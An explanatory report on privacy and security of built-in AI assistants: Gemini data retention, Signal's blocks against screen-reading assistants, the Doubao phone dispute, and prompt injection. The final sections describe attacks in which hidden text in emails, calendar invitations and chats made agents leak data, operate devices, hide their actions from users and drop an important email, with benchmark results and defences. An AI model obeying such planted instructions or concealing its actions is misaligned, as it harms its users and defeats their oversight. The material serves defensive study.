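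Neither was out by the end of August, but a test version of an Android 17 update had an "Agents" page in the privacy settings, for agents that can get information or act within apps. *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (Android Authority, 2026) reported that the page was still empty except for a prompt to install an agent. Bonggolto's *Android 17 QPR2 is here* (2026) reported the update's general release on 10 November.

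The planned history would be easier to read than the Windows event logs or Apple's exported file, but it would give little detail. A list of apps could show that an assistant used the chat app yesterday, but probably not that it read 30 messages to find one address. The history would also cover only 24 hours, so if a user noticed a problem on Thursday that had started on Monday, it would no longer show what happened that day.

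### The activity setting

Gemini keeps its own record of chats in the user's Google account. Until November 2026, one setting, Keep activity, controlled both whether Google saved this history and whether it used the chats to train AI models. The setting was on by default for adults with personal accounts, according to the anoni.net community's *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026).

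While Gemini's activity setting is on, Google saves the user's chats and anything shared in them, such as files and screens. Google deletes this history after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit. The user can look through the history and delete parts of it.

Human reviewers read some chats to judge Gemini's answers and look for misuse. Google disconnects these chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, and keeps them for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. Disconnecting the account protects the user only partially, because details in a chat about their home or family can still identify them.

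During screen automation, Gemini takes screenshots, which can include anything visible in the app. If the Keep activity setting is on, trained reviewers look at these screenshots and Google uses them to improve its services. A user who lets Gemini order dinner may not expect a reviewer to see the address on the order screen.

Turning off Keep activity stops Google from using future chats for training, unless the user sends feedback. Reviewers may still read chats to protect Google, its users and the public. When a user sends feedback, even about a single answer, Google also collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including any files and content from connected apps, and can keep the reviewed material for three years.

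Turning off Keep activity also stops Gemini from using Google Workspace, which includes Gmail, and from carrying out tasks in a browser on Google's servers. People who want Gemini to search their mail therefore have to let it keep a history. Until the recent change, this also meant contributing to training.

### The July 2025 notice

In 2025 Google loosened one of these ties, which many people saw as a setback for privacy rather than an improvement. It announced a few weeks in advance that from 7 July Gemini would be able to use Phone, Messages, WhatsApp and Utilities "whether your Gemini Apps Activity is on or off", as Gadget Hacks quoted it. Gemini Apps Activity was the setting's name at the time.

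The wording made it sound as though Google was about to ignore users' choice. People who had turned the setting off, perhaps used to "off" meaning "no access", now read that Gemini would access their messages anyway. Gadget Hacks read it that way and called the switch much less meaningful.

The setting's name referred to saving activity, but turning it off had apparently also prevented Gemini from using these apps. After the change, people could ask Gemini to send a text without having their requests saved or used for training, which improves privacy. But for anyone who had relied on the setting to keep Gemini out of WhatsApp, the change automatically removed that block. They now have to disconnect WhatsApp in a separate menu.

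The word "access" was also ambiguous, since in a short notice it could mean calling someone or sending a message, or it could mean reading old conversations. Google's current documents are more specific. Gemini processes the phone's call and message logs, contacts and device settings to place calls and send messages. Google also says that it does not end-to-end encrypt messages that people create and send with Gemini. If the user dictates a WhatsApp message, WhatsApp encrypts it on the way to the recipient, but Gemini has already handled the text.

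### Two months instead of 72 hours

Google has always kept chats for some time even when users turn the history off. Until recently it saved these chats for 72 hours. On 16 November 2026, it updated its privacy page to say that it would save future ones for around two months (Dellinger, 2026, *Google to Keep AI Chat Logs for Two Months*), about 20 times as long. OpenAI and Anthropic keep comparable chats for about 30 days, though both may hold some for longer.

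Google announced this together with a change that instead gives users more control over their data. *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training* (McNeal, 2026) describes new settings that let people keep their history without letting Google train models on it. Both changes were to reach users worldwide over the following weeks.

The Ukrainian report *Google зберігатиме чати Gemini протягом 2 місяців, замість 72 годин* (Сизов, 2026) says that both new settings will be off by default for people who had turned Keep activity off. For those who had it on, history stays on, and they can decide separately about training. The two-month period also applies to temporary chats, which people use to keep a particular conversation out of their history.

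The update helps people who like to look up old chats but don't want to train Google's models. It is worse for people who turned everything off because they wanted Google to keep as little data as possible. They probably care most about how long Google keeps their data, and no setting restores the 72-hour retention period.

Google cites safety as its reason for keeping chats longer. It says that AI systems are getting smarter and that it uses the saved chats to answer users, process feedback and protect people. Keeping them longer could well help with misuse discovered only after several weeks, but Google declined to tell Gizmodo why it needed the extra time. Answering users can't be much of the reason, because Gemini used only the last 24 hours of such a chat as context, according to Google's October notice.

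When the history is off, chats also don't appear in the user's activity, though Google keeps them for two months. Users who want to check what Gemini did have to leave the history on, which means Google keeps the record for longer.

### Accessibility permissions and other companies' agents

Agents from other companies normally can't get the AppFunctions permission, but they can ask users for other permissions. Whittaker writes that agents such as Meta's Muse encourage people to grant deep permissions during set-up, and that such agents often use the phone's accessibility settings.

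Those settings are for tools like screen readers, which read the screen aloud to blind people, and programs that press buttons for people who can't use a touchscreen. These tools need very broad access because their users can't use the phone properly unless they work in every app, including banking and private messaging apps. An agent with this access can read and operate most of what the user can, which is why Whittaker calls the access a "skeleton key".

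Gemini's screen automation is narrow compared with accessibility access. It covers selected apps, runs on a separate virtual screen, and should hand certain listed steps back to the user. An agent with accessibility access may have similar limits, but that depends on its developer.

If an app developer tries to shut such agents out by hiding the app's text from accessibility tools, the text is also hidden from screen readers, and blind people can no longer read their own messages. Blocking screenshots does less harm to screen readers because they normally work with the text that the app supplies. But it may do little against an agent that uses the same text, and it can hinder people who rely on software to describe images on the screen.

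Android could instead restrict accessibility access to genuine assistive tools, but someone would have to decide which tools qualify. A small developer's program for a rare disability might fail a test that a large company passes. An agent that books rides may be a convenience for most people but the only practical way to use a ride app for someone who can't hold a phone steady. It would make more sense to give outside agents an official way to operate apps, with its own limits. Agents would then have less reason to ask for accessibility access, and apps could refuse them without blocking the access that blind people need.

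### Booking the ride with Gemini

Suppose a user has a Pixel 10 in the US and wants Gemini to take a friend's address from an encrypted chat and book a ride there. Gemini could search for the message if the chat app offered a function for that. The app's developer has good reason not to offer one, because the app can't identify the assistant that would receive the result.

The user can instead open the chat and ask Gemini to book a ride "there". Gemini then captures the screen without an explicit request to do so, and reads the address along with any other messages on display. If the chat app is Signal with its default settings, the capture fails and the user has to copy the address into the request.

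To book the ride, Gemini first checks whether the ride company has a connected app. If it doesn't, but Google supports its ride app, Gemini opens that app on the virtual phone and enters the address. The user can watch or do something else. According to Google's instructions, the user confirms the booking as the final step, so they should still be able to correct a wrong street number then. Gemini should also ask before sending the driver a message.

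By then the address may be in several places. The ride company has it, as it would after any booking. The Gemini chat also contains it, and Google keeps that chat for 18 months by default. Screenshots of the ride app may show the address next to the user's pick-up point, and a reviewer may see the screenshots.

When a user turns off Gemini's chat history, Google doesn't use the chats for training, but under the new rule it still keeps them for about two months. If a chat includes a friend's message, Google may keep that message even if the friend set it to disappear after a day.

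## Apps that block the assistant, with Signal as the main example

A person whose message ends up in a friend's Gemini history can do little about it. The chat app's developer can do more, because the app draws the window that the assistant reads and can often keep that window out of screenshots. Signal, an encrypted messaging app run by a nonprofit foundation, began doing this on Windows in May 2025 and on phones in November 2026. Other companies have also blocked assistants from their apps, and some had business reasons.

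### Signal's argument

The case that Whittaker made on 20 November 2026 rests on three premises:

1. End-to-end encryption protects a message only on its way from one device to another.
2. An assistant that reads the screen gets the text after the device has decrypted it.
3. Everyone in a chat has a copy, so one person's assistant can expose what all the others wrote.

If these claims are true, Signal can no longer guarantee privacy by itself, however good its encryption. Whittaker calls this an existential threat to Signal. *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging* (Nolan, 2025) reports that she had used the same phrase about AI agents a year earlier.

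*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) explains that with end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message, and nobody else can learn anything about it, even whether it contains a particular word. A summary that an outsider can read would therefore break this guarantee, just as a full copy would. But the guarantee holds only if the devices at both ends are secure, and people depend on device makers for that security.

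There is little doubt that these features capture text, since they exist to read the screen. It is less certain that they store it. Recall does so by design, and Google by default saves screens that people share with Gemini. It is unclear whether Siri AI stores the text. Whittaker first writes that the new agents are "potentially" capturing and storing Signal data, and later in the same post that they do.

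The risk from other people's devices grows with the size of the group. If one Signal user in ten let an assistant read their chats, and users joined groups at random, about two-thirds of ten-person groups would include at least one such user. That user's assistant could read the group's chat even if the other nine members had turned theirs off.

### The user's choice, screenshots and local storage

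A user's choice to have an assistant is a good reason to let it see that user's own messages, but a friend in the same chat made no such choice. Knodel and colleagues recommend that assistants in encrypted chats stay off until someone opts in, and they list the whole group's consent as one of the things that make an opt-in meaningful. Signal also lets users turn its block off, so the block mainly affects people who never thought about whether an assistant should see their chats.

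Another answer is that a recipient could always take a screenshot, which Knodel and colleagues accept. No technology can let people read a message and also stop them from showing it to others. But a recipient has to decide to share a message, while a device can send out copies without its owner doing anything.

How much this difference matters depends on the assistant. Recall takes snapshots every few seconds without being asked. Gemini infers from the user's question whether to look at the screen. Siri's onscreen awareness works only when the user asks about the display, which is much closer to a friend showing someone a letter. So Signal's argument is strongest against Recall and weaker against Siri.

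A third answer is that the data may never leave the device. Knodel and colleagues consider this very important. They say AI features may be compatible with encryption, and that developers should process messages on the device where possible. Signal is more sceptical. In *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*, a post on Signal's blog, jlund (2025) warns that a local model with enough permissions could scan someone's files and build a profile for advertisers.

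That example is hypothetical, but a court case provides a real one, though it didn't involve AI. In April 2026, Schneier (2026) wrote about testimony that iPhones kept copies of Signal messages shown in lock-screen previews. Techlore reports that investigators who had the phone could read incoming messages this way, even though Signal was no longer installed. John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said in a statement reproduced in EPIC's *CNET* (2026) that people who delete a secure messaging app reasonably expect their messages to be deleted too. Apple has since fixed the problem.

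An assistant's index or saved conversations could outlast the original messages in the same way, and police or a thief who unlocked the phone could read them.

Many requests also go to a server, and an agent's screenshots can reveal far more there than its task requires. In *PriMobiBench*, Cen, Cong and colleagues (2026) planted 2,960 private details about 50 invented users in recorded sessions of phone agents working in 16 apps. They then gave the screenshots to AI models, as a curious provider might. The models extracted up to 82.5% of the details. They also inferred facts about a user from scattered clues, such as app icons and notifications, 60 to 70% of the time. The details were artificial, so real screens might give different figures, and the experiment doesn't show that any provider does this.

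### Copyright protection for chats

Signal first blocked Recall on 21 May 2025, soon after Microsoft released the rebuilt version. Signal's Windows program now marks its chats as copyrighted material, using a Windows feature meant for films. Screenshots of a marked window are empty, and according to Microsoft's documentation, the mark also keeps the content out of Recall. The setting, called Screen security, is on by default on Windows 11.

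jlund was frank that this was a workaround. Microsoft had given developers no simple way to keep only Recall out of their apps, although Recall skips private browser windows by default. jlund argued that private messages deserve at least as much caution.

The copyright mark that blocks Recall also blocks screenshots that users take themselves, and it may interfere with screen readers and magnifiers. Signal therefore made the setting easy to find and turn off, but users have to confirm a warning first so that nobody does it by accident.

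### The blocks on iPhone and Android

Signal took similar steps on phones in November 2026, but the iPhone and Android versions work differently. On iOS 27, Signal blocks all screenshots of the app, including the preview shown when the user switches between apps. The setting, called Block Siri AI, is on by default, which Klosowski (2026) welcomes in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*. Pogorelec (2026), in *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages*, took a screenshot and got a Signal logo on a white background. This confirmed that ordinary screenshots fail, but Pogorelec didn't report asking an assistant to read the chat.

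On many Android phones other than Google's Pixels, an app that has disabled screenshots can't tell when the user tries to take one, so it can't explain why nothing happened. Signal therefore decided to turn on Screen security only when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. A prompt lets the user turn it off again. *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026) found in the app's source code that this prompt then doesn't reappear for 90 days.

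| System | When Signal blocks capture by default | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 11 | Always | Screenshots of Signal, and perhaps some accessibility tools |
| iPhone with iOS 27 | Always | Screenshots of Signal |
| Android | Once Signal detects an assistant trying to read the screen | Screenshots of Signal from then on |
| Mac | Never | Nothing |

### What still gets through

Signal offers no block on the Mac because it has found no reliable way to prevent screenshots there. macOS lets an app protect itself only against continuous screen recording, while most agents take single screenshots. Signal advises Mac users to add Signal to Siri's Excluded Apps instead. Android users have no such list for Gemini. They can turn off automatic screen reading only for all apps at once, so Signal's own block gives them a control they otherwise lack.

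Whittaker also admits that blocking screenshots doesn't stop agents from getting the same text in other ways. For example, an agent might find messages in files already on the device. Agents from other companies are a further problem because users often grant them accessibility permissions. Smalley (2026), in *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems to protect data*, mentions recent reports that Meta's agent Muse had accessed and processed Signal conversations.

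Signal's block also works only on devices where it is turned on. One group member could still expose the whole conversation by using a Mac, turning the block off, or using an Android phone on which Signal can't detect the assistant. The block makes accidental exposure less likely, but it can't restore the guarantee that Whittaker says Signal has lost.

### Guesswork and talks

Signal had to design these blocks without knowing exactly how the assistants work, despite months of what Whittaker calls "forensic investigations" on Android and iOS. A developer who doesn't know every route to the data can't block them all, and Apple or Google could add a new one in an update.

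Whittaker is "cautiously optimistic" about the developer opt-out Signal wants, because Google and Apple are discussing it with Signal. Neither company has said much in public. Smalley reports that Google and Microsoft declined to comment and Apple didn't immediately respond.

Google has already built something similar for another purpose. According to Android Developers, Google's site for app makers, Android 16 lets an app use one line of code to protect sensitive data from malicious programs that misuse accessibility features. This weakens any claim that an operating system can't let apps restrict access to their screens, though it doesn't prove that a general opt-out from assistants would be as easy. Google may also be less willing to let apps block its own assistant, Gemini, than to let them block malware.

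### Brave and AdGuard against Recall

The browser Brave blocks Recall without blocking screenshots. Sahib's *Brave blocks Microsoft Recall by default* announced the change in July 2025, for version 1.81 on Windows. Recall already skipped private windows in supported browsers, so Brave tells Windows that all its tabs are private, according to a company explanation quoted in Slashdot's *Brave Browser Blocks Microsoft Recall By Default* (2025). CyberInsider notes that this stops Recall without the side effects of Signal's method.

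The difference between browsers and Signal is mostly due to the options Microsoft gave them. Browsers could block Recall alone, but Signal had to block every kind of screenshot to keep Recall out. A proper opt-out for chat apps would have avoided most of the problems Signal's users now have as a result.

AdGuard, which makes ad-blocking software, added its own block the same month. Engadget's *Brave and AdGuard now block Microsoft Recall by default* quotes the company's view that "the very idea of background screen captures is unsettling". But TweakTown's *Brave and AdGuard block Windows 11's divisive Recall feature* says AdGuard's block was not on by default.

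Both companies market themselves on privacy, so blocking an unpopular Microsoft feature was also good advertising. That doesn't count against the blocks, which gave customers roughly the privacy they wanted. But someone who turned on Recall to find things they had seen before, such as a red sofa, won't find the sofa if they saw it in Brave.

### The Doubao phone

A dispute in China in December 2025 was much harder on users. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also makes the chatbot Doubao. It had 172 million monthly users that September, the most of any Chinese AI app, according to Caixin Global (2025). On 1 December, ByteDance introduced a Doubao assistant that works at the operating-system level. It came on the Nubia M153, a phone that ZTE sold in small numbers for 3,499 yuan (about $495). Users could ask it to compare prices across shopping apps, book a restaurant or answer messages.

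Doubao operated apps by reading the screen and simulating taps. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* reports that ZTE had given it the INJECT_EVENTS permission, which phone makers usually reserve for their own system components. Unlike Gemini's screen automation, which began in selected apps, Doubao was supposed to work in almost any app, whether or not the developer wanted it.

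Within days, many of the apps stopped working with Doubao. *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025) reports that when users tried to run the messaging app WeChat through the assistant, they saw an error message about an abnormal login environment and WeChat logged them out. Two large banking apps also reportedly blocked the assistant. Users then had trouble with the shopping app Taobao, the payment service Alipay and the game Honor of Kings, according to Caixin Global.

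Reports differ on whether the apps rejected the assistant or the whole phone. Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025) says several Alibaba apps were refusing logins. Webull's *Why TikTok Owner's AI Phone Is Making China's Apps Nervous* cites an owner of the phone who could no longer use Doubao in four popular apps, and says people could still log in by hand but faced restrictions if Doubao took over. Blocking only the assistant is much easier to defend, because the customer can still use the app.

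Tencent, which owns WeChat, denied targeting the phone and suggested that users had triggered its existing security checks. This is plausible because criminals also use programs that tap the screen to take over accounts, and an app may not be able to tell a helpful agent from a harmful one. Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) likewise attributes the warnings and logouts to the way Doubao imitated a human user.

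But Tencent and Alibaba also had business reasons to keep Doubao out. People in China use WeChat to chat, pay and book things, and Lawfare questions whether Tencent would give ByteDance the traffic and data it had kept inside the app. If an agent compares prices and gives the customer one answer, the customer sees fewer of a shopping app's advertisements and may buy from a competitor.

ByteDance gave way by turning off Doubao's control of WeChat and restricting the assistant in finance apps, games and apps that pay out rewards. But it also called for protecting users' lawful right to use AI, China Daily (2025) reported. Media claimed that regulators had summoned ByteDance's executives over security and competition, but a source familiar with the matter called this untrue, according to TechNode (2025).

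### Whose interests a block serves

Signal and WeChat both refused to work with an assistant that some of their users wanted. Signal's refusal seems much easier to justify, partly because users can override it. Signal blocks screenshots by default, but users can allow them again in the settings. WeChat had no such setting for people who wanted Doubao to run it. If a company is protecting its users, it can usually warn them and then let them override the block.

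However, a block that users can't turn off can sometimes be good for them. A bank may have to cover the loss if someone empties a customer's account, and a thief who controls the phone would click through any warning. In a game, a player whose agent collects rewards all night is cheating the others. ByteDance's own restrictions covered finance, rewards and gaming, where the security argument is strongest. But comparing the prices of two pairs of shoes doesn't put anyone's account in danger, so a shop that forbids agents from doing it is more likely to be protecting its sales.

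Blocking an assistant is also easier to justify when the app is protecting other people's information. Signal keeps an assistant away from messages that other people wrote in confidence, while a shopping app that blocks a customer's assistant from seeing their order history is withholding the customer's own information. If WeChat let an agent from Tencent, its owner, do what it refused to let Doubao do, security would be a poor explanation for the refusal unless the Tencent agent had better safeguards.

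More apps are going to block assistants. SC Media's *Signal blocks AI agents from accessing private messages* (2026) describes Signal's decision as part of a wider trend, with Amazon, Walmart and financial companies putting up barriers to unauthorised bots. Most companies that do this will probably cite security or privacy, and many will be partly right.

Some campaigners want app developers to have more power than Signal has claimed for itself. The digital rights group Fight for the Future (2026) began a campaign in March, partly out of concern for activists who organise on Signal. In *AI SNITCHES*, an open letter to six AI companies, the group asks for a signal that developers could use to ban agents from an app and that users could not override. This would protect a Signal group from a careless member. But Taobao could also use it to shut out every shopping agent, and other apps could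 use it to block agents that disabled users need to press buttons for them. An opt-out that users can reverse would give Signal most of what it needs, and would give companies like Alibaba, which owns Taobao, much less power over their customers.

The same letter has a better idea for chats, which is to let any participant ban agents from a private conversation. That would give the friend a say, and a shop couldn't use it to protect its sales. But it would also cause new disputes, because one cautious person in a group of 50 could take away an assistant that another member depends on to read and answer messages. The rule would need an exception for people who depend on an assistant, and the other members would have to accept that it still reads what they write.

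Apps and assistants may be able to hide part of the screen instead of all of it. Cen and colleagues also tested a filter that removes private details the task doesn't need before a screenshot goes to the server. It cut the models' success at building profiles by up to 58%, while the agents' performance on their tasks fell by only about 8%. If the user asked for a ride to a friend's address, such a filter could hide the rest of the chat but not the address, which the assistant needs to book the ride.

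## Hidden instructions in what the assistant reads

Signal's block keeps an assistant away from private messages. Users may also need protection from what their assistant reads, because anyone who can put text in front of it can try to give it instructions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an email with hidden text. When the user asks an agent to summarise the inbox, the agent follows the hidden instructions and forwards a month of internal messages to the attacker. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without having to choose a victim.

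### How text becomes an order

An ordinary mail program only displays the words of an email. A language model receives its maker's rules, the user's request and the email as one sequence, and bases its response on all of it. Markers show where each part begins, but the model gives some parts more authority than others only because it was trained to. Nothing in its design prevents it from following an instruction in the email. Screenshots have the same problem, because the model also reads the words in them.

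Assistants would be much less useful if they ignored every instruction in outside text. People want help with installation guides, recipes and a colleague's request for an answer by Friday, which all contain instructions. The assistant has to judge which instructions serve its user, and attackers try to make theirs look helpful.

Permissions don't solve this, because the operating system checks whether a program may do something, but not why the program is doing it. If the user has let an assistant read mail and send messages, it can still do both when it follows a stranger's instruction. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its real authority for the wrong person. The stranger doesn't need malicious software or any access to the device.

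### Private data, outside content and a way to send

LLM Wiki's *Prompt Injection* describes a "lethal trifecta" in which an agent has access to private data, reads content from outside, and can send data out. If any of these conditions is missing, an attacker can't use the agent to steal the data.

Built-in assistants can often read private data, take in text written by outsiders, and send information out. A mailbox alone provides the first two, since it holds private messages and anyone can write to it. The third may be less obvious than a "send" button, because just opening a web page can pass information to the site's owner.

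Only data theft requires all three conditions. An attacker can make an agent delete files or order goods if the agent reads outside content and can take actions, even if no private data leaves the device. Removing an agent's internet access therefore does more to prevent data theft than to prevent file deletion.

Booking the ride to a friend's address meets all three conditions. If the address is in a group chat, any member could try to change the destination or obtain the address.

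### The calendar invitations that steered Gemini

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrated 14 attacks on Gemini's web and phone apps and on Google Assistant, which also used Gemini. The researchers planted instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. An attacker needed only the victim's email address, and the victim only had to make an ordinary request about their meetings, mail or files.

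Gemini then opened the windows of an apartment, switched on its boiler and deleted calendar events. It started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user, and sent meeting titles and the subject of an email to an outside website. The user had good reasons for giving Gemini most of the access it needed, since someone who connects their windows to an assistant wants it to open them on request. On the phone, Gemini could also start other apps, so an attack on the assistant could use their permissions too.

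Nassi and colleagues used only their own accounts and devices. They showed what was possible but did not measure how often it worked. They rated 10 of the 14 outcomes as high risk or worse.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In a statement that June, the company said it had added more confirmations before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers that look for hidden instructions. It had tested these internally and given them to all users before the study came out. Google also called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on working products.

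The study did not test these fixes. It estimated that its own list of defences, which only partly overlaps with Google's, would reduce every risk to medium or lower, because it assumed that an attacker would then need expert knowledge, expensive hardware and months of preparation. That may be right, but other researchers have since found attacks on well-defended models that required much less.

### Experiments on computers and phones

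Researchers measure how often agents follow hidden instructions by giving them ordinary tasks and planting instructions in the content they encounter. *VPI-Bench* (2025) put such instructions on web pages in 306 test cases across five platforms. The attacks succeeded up to 51% of the time against agents that operate a whole computer, and up to 100% of the time against agents that operate only a browser.

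For *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) built a Linux computer with copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. An agent had to install software, change a setting or set up a project with help from these sites. The attacker could write only where any visitor could, such as in a forum comment, and tried to make the agent steal, damage or block access to something on the computer. An earlier benchmark, OS-Harm, had used an AI model to judge the results. Liao and colleagues argued that hidden instructions could mislead the judge too, so they used programs that checked what had happened on the computer.

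Each agent started on the page containing the attack and ran all 864 cases three times. A case counted as a success for the attacker if any of the three runs succeeded. Attacks succeeded in 66% of cases against GPT-4o and 43% against the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's agent Operator had the lowest rate, 7.6%, partly because it asks for approval before critical steps. GPT-4o attempted the attacker's task in 92% of cases, so in many of the cases where the attack did not succeed, it had tried to carry out the task and failed.

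More capable agents fail less often. A later test used 50 tasks chosen because attacks had worked best on them, and agents had to find the page containing the attack themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 rarely failed to find it, and the attacks succeeded in 83% of its runs. Its successor, Opus 4.6, recognised the attack in half of the tasks and followed the hidden instructions in the other half.

Phone agents have similar weaknesses. In *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), which tests agents in Android apps, attacks on one model trained specifically to operate screens succeeded in 44% of 106 cases. The model finished the user's own task in only 51%. *MIRAGE* (2026) planted instructions in the kind of content users post, tested five phone agents on 1,111 samples, and found all five vulnerable. The success rate depended most on the attacker's aim, then on the app, and least on the model. At least 30% of attacks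 worked in Amazon, X, Facebook and Temu, but fewer did in WhatsApp and Telegram, where an attacker has less room on the screen.

Other experiments found chats more dangerous. In *LivePI* (2026), group chat attacks succeeded against every model tested, while email attacks succeeded 2% to 20% of the time, depending on the model. Chat was also the most effective route in the *RedTeamCUA* experiment, and Liao and colleagues suggest that agents may trust a direct message more than a public comment. Results may differ between experiments because of how the agent receives the chat. An agent that looks at a screenshot of WhatsApp sees small bubbles of text, while one connected to the chat as a participant may treat each message as a request.

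### A public competition

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) let the public attack 13 models. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts across 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Most scenarios also required the agent to hide what it had done, so its final answer had to look normal. Many users read only that answer. An activity log could reveal the harmful step, but logs are often too long and complicated for people to check.

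Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the agents operated a screen, the rates for these two models were 1.1% and 16.2%.

The attack success rate for Opus 4.5 was 0.5% in the competition and 83% in *RedTeamCUA*. The competition counted every attempt, including clumsy ones by beginners, while *RedTeamCUA* used tasks on which attacks had already worked well against other agents. But the competition also made some things easier for attackers, who could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Neither figure gives the chance that a given user's assistant will follow an attacker's hidden instructions, which also depends on how many people attempt attacks.

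One attack template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues also took the 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where 44% to 81% of them worked. This suggests that the weakness lies in how models generally learn to follow instructions, so a company can't remove it by fixing one product.

### Results for models of late 2026

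The competition's organiser, Gray Swan, turned the best attacks into a benchmark and has kept adding to it. In September 2026, Anthropic published results from it for a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1. Attackers succeeded against that model 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time within 15. The 15-attempt success rate was 9.2% for the best model from another company and between 24% and 53% for most others.

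A fixed set of attacks can make a model look safer than it is. The Decoder reported a 15-attempt attack success rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 on an earlier version of the benchmark. The rate was 4.8% on the September version, which had 670 more attacks and nine more scenarios. Other test conditions had also changed, so the new attacks may not explain the whole difference.

Anthropic therefore also uses automated attackers that practise on the test scenarios. Its results for Fable 5.1 vary greatly with the type of work:

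| Work | Attempts | Success without added filters | Success with added filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer's screen | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Using a browser | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% | 0% |
| Writing code, against the stronger of two attackers | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The browser test was easier because its attacks had been developed against an older Claude model. The screen result is the most relevant to built-in assistants, and it has improved quickly. In early 2026, according to VentureBeat, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time.

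The high coding figure comes from an older model, Opus 4.8, which answers requests about hacking that a separate filter suspects are dangerous. All the successful attacks in that test were on Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. The filter was meant to guard against dangerous hacking requests, but it had exposed users to attacks through hidden instructions. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

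Progress elsewhere is uneven. OpenAI reported attack success rates of about 3% to 4% for its GPT-5.6 models when attacks came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). In *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark, 19.6% of attacks across all the models succeeded, and GPT-5 did worse than the smaller GPT-5-Nano. Models also change quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's replacement on 9 November.

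Most of these experiments tested models in set-ups built by researchers, so they don't show how Copilot, Siri AI or Gemini's screen automation would perform with all their own protections in place. Companies also publish results from different tests, which makes their models hard to compare, as VentureBeat found for four of them in June 2026.

### Comparing the defences

Some defences make it less likely that an attack will work, and others limit what it can do if it does.

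| Defence | How it works | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns to disregard orders in outside text | Lowers the chance of success |
| Filters | Another program checks what the model reads or is about to do | Lowers the chance of success |
| Confirmation | The user approves sensitive steps | Can stop a misled agent before it does harm |
| Separation | Outside text can supply facts but can't choose the agent's next step | Lowers the chance and limits the damage |
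| Containment | The operating system restricts files, apps and network access | Limits the damage |

**Training** has the best recent evidence, because the newest Claude models resist many attacks even without special filters. But the results depend heavily on how a company trains the model. Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to put trusted instructions first, followed the attacker's instructions in about half of the 50 hard *RedTeamCUA* tasks. Telling an agent to look out for attacks also helped little, and attacks still succeeded about 50% of the time against two of the agents.

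Filters have a mixed record. The best outside filter that Liao and colleagues tested detected only 30% of the attacks. Anthropic's filters cut attackers' success rate in the hard coding test by more than three-quarters, but at least one attack still got through in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Attackers can also adapt. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which newer attacks easily got past defences once reported to stop every attack.

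Operator's confirmation checks greatly reduced the success rate of attacks. Across all 864 cases, attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time if the user always stopped the agent when a check revealed the attack, and 31% of the time if the user approved everything. Real users will fall somewhere in between, and those who approve prompts without reading them will be closer to 31%.

In the test of 50 hard tasks, Operator's warnings about suspected hidden instructions stopped 30 attacks, while its ordinary requests for permission stopped only three. A request for permission to send a file may look like a normal part of the job, whereas a warning alerts the user to a possible attack. Gemini's requests for confirmation before sensitive steps are mostly ordinary permission requests, as far as Google describes them.

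**Separation** tries to add the distinction between instructions and data that a language model lacks. One part of the system makes a plan from the user's request alone, and another reads the outside text but can't add steps to the plan. For the ride, the plan would be to find the address and book a car to it. A malicious message could still supply a false address, but it couldn't make the agent forward the chat.

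This would protect better than a filter because it wouldn't depend on recognising an attack. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs of this kind because the same attacks work on so many models. Nassi and colleagues propose, but didn't test, a simpler rule under which an assistant that has just read outside data can't start other tools without the user's confirmation. Separation makes an agent less flexible, however, because some requests, such as "Do what Lisa asks in her email," require the email to determine the steps.

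**Containment**, which Microsoft's agent accounts and containers provide, still works when an attacker has completely misled the model. But the limits have to be narrow to help much, and none of the experiments above measures how much harm they prevent.

Containers also can't prevent harm that looks like the agent's normal work. In one of the competition's scenarios, an agent sorting mail marked a message about an important contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary. The agent needed permission to mark messages as read, so a container would have allowed this. Nassi and colleagues suggest that assistants should report what they have done and offer an undo button. This would help with the deadline email if the user saw the report in time, but it can't bring back data the agent has already sent.

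Users can lower the risk a little themselves. In the *RedTeamCUA* experiment, attacks worked less often when the user's request was more specific, so pasting the friend's address into the request may help here too.

### How much a low rate protects

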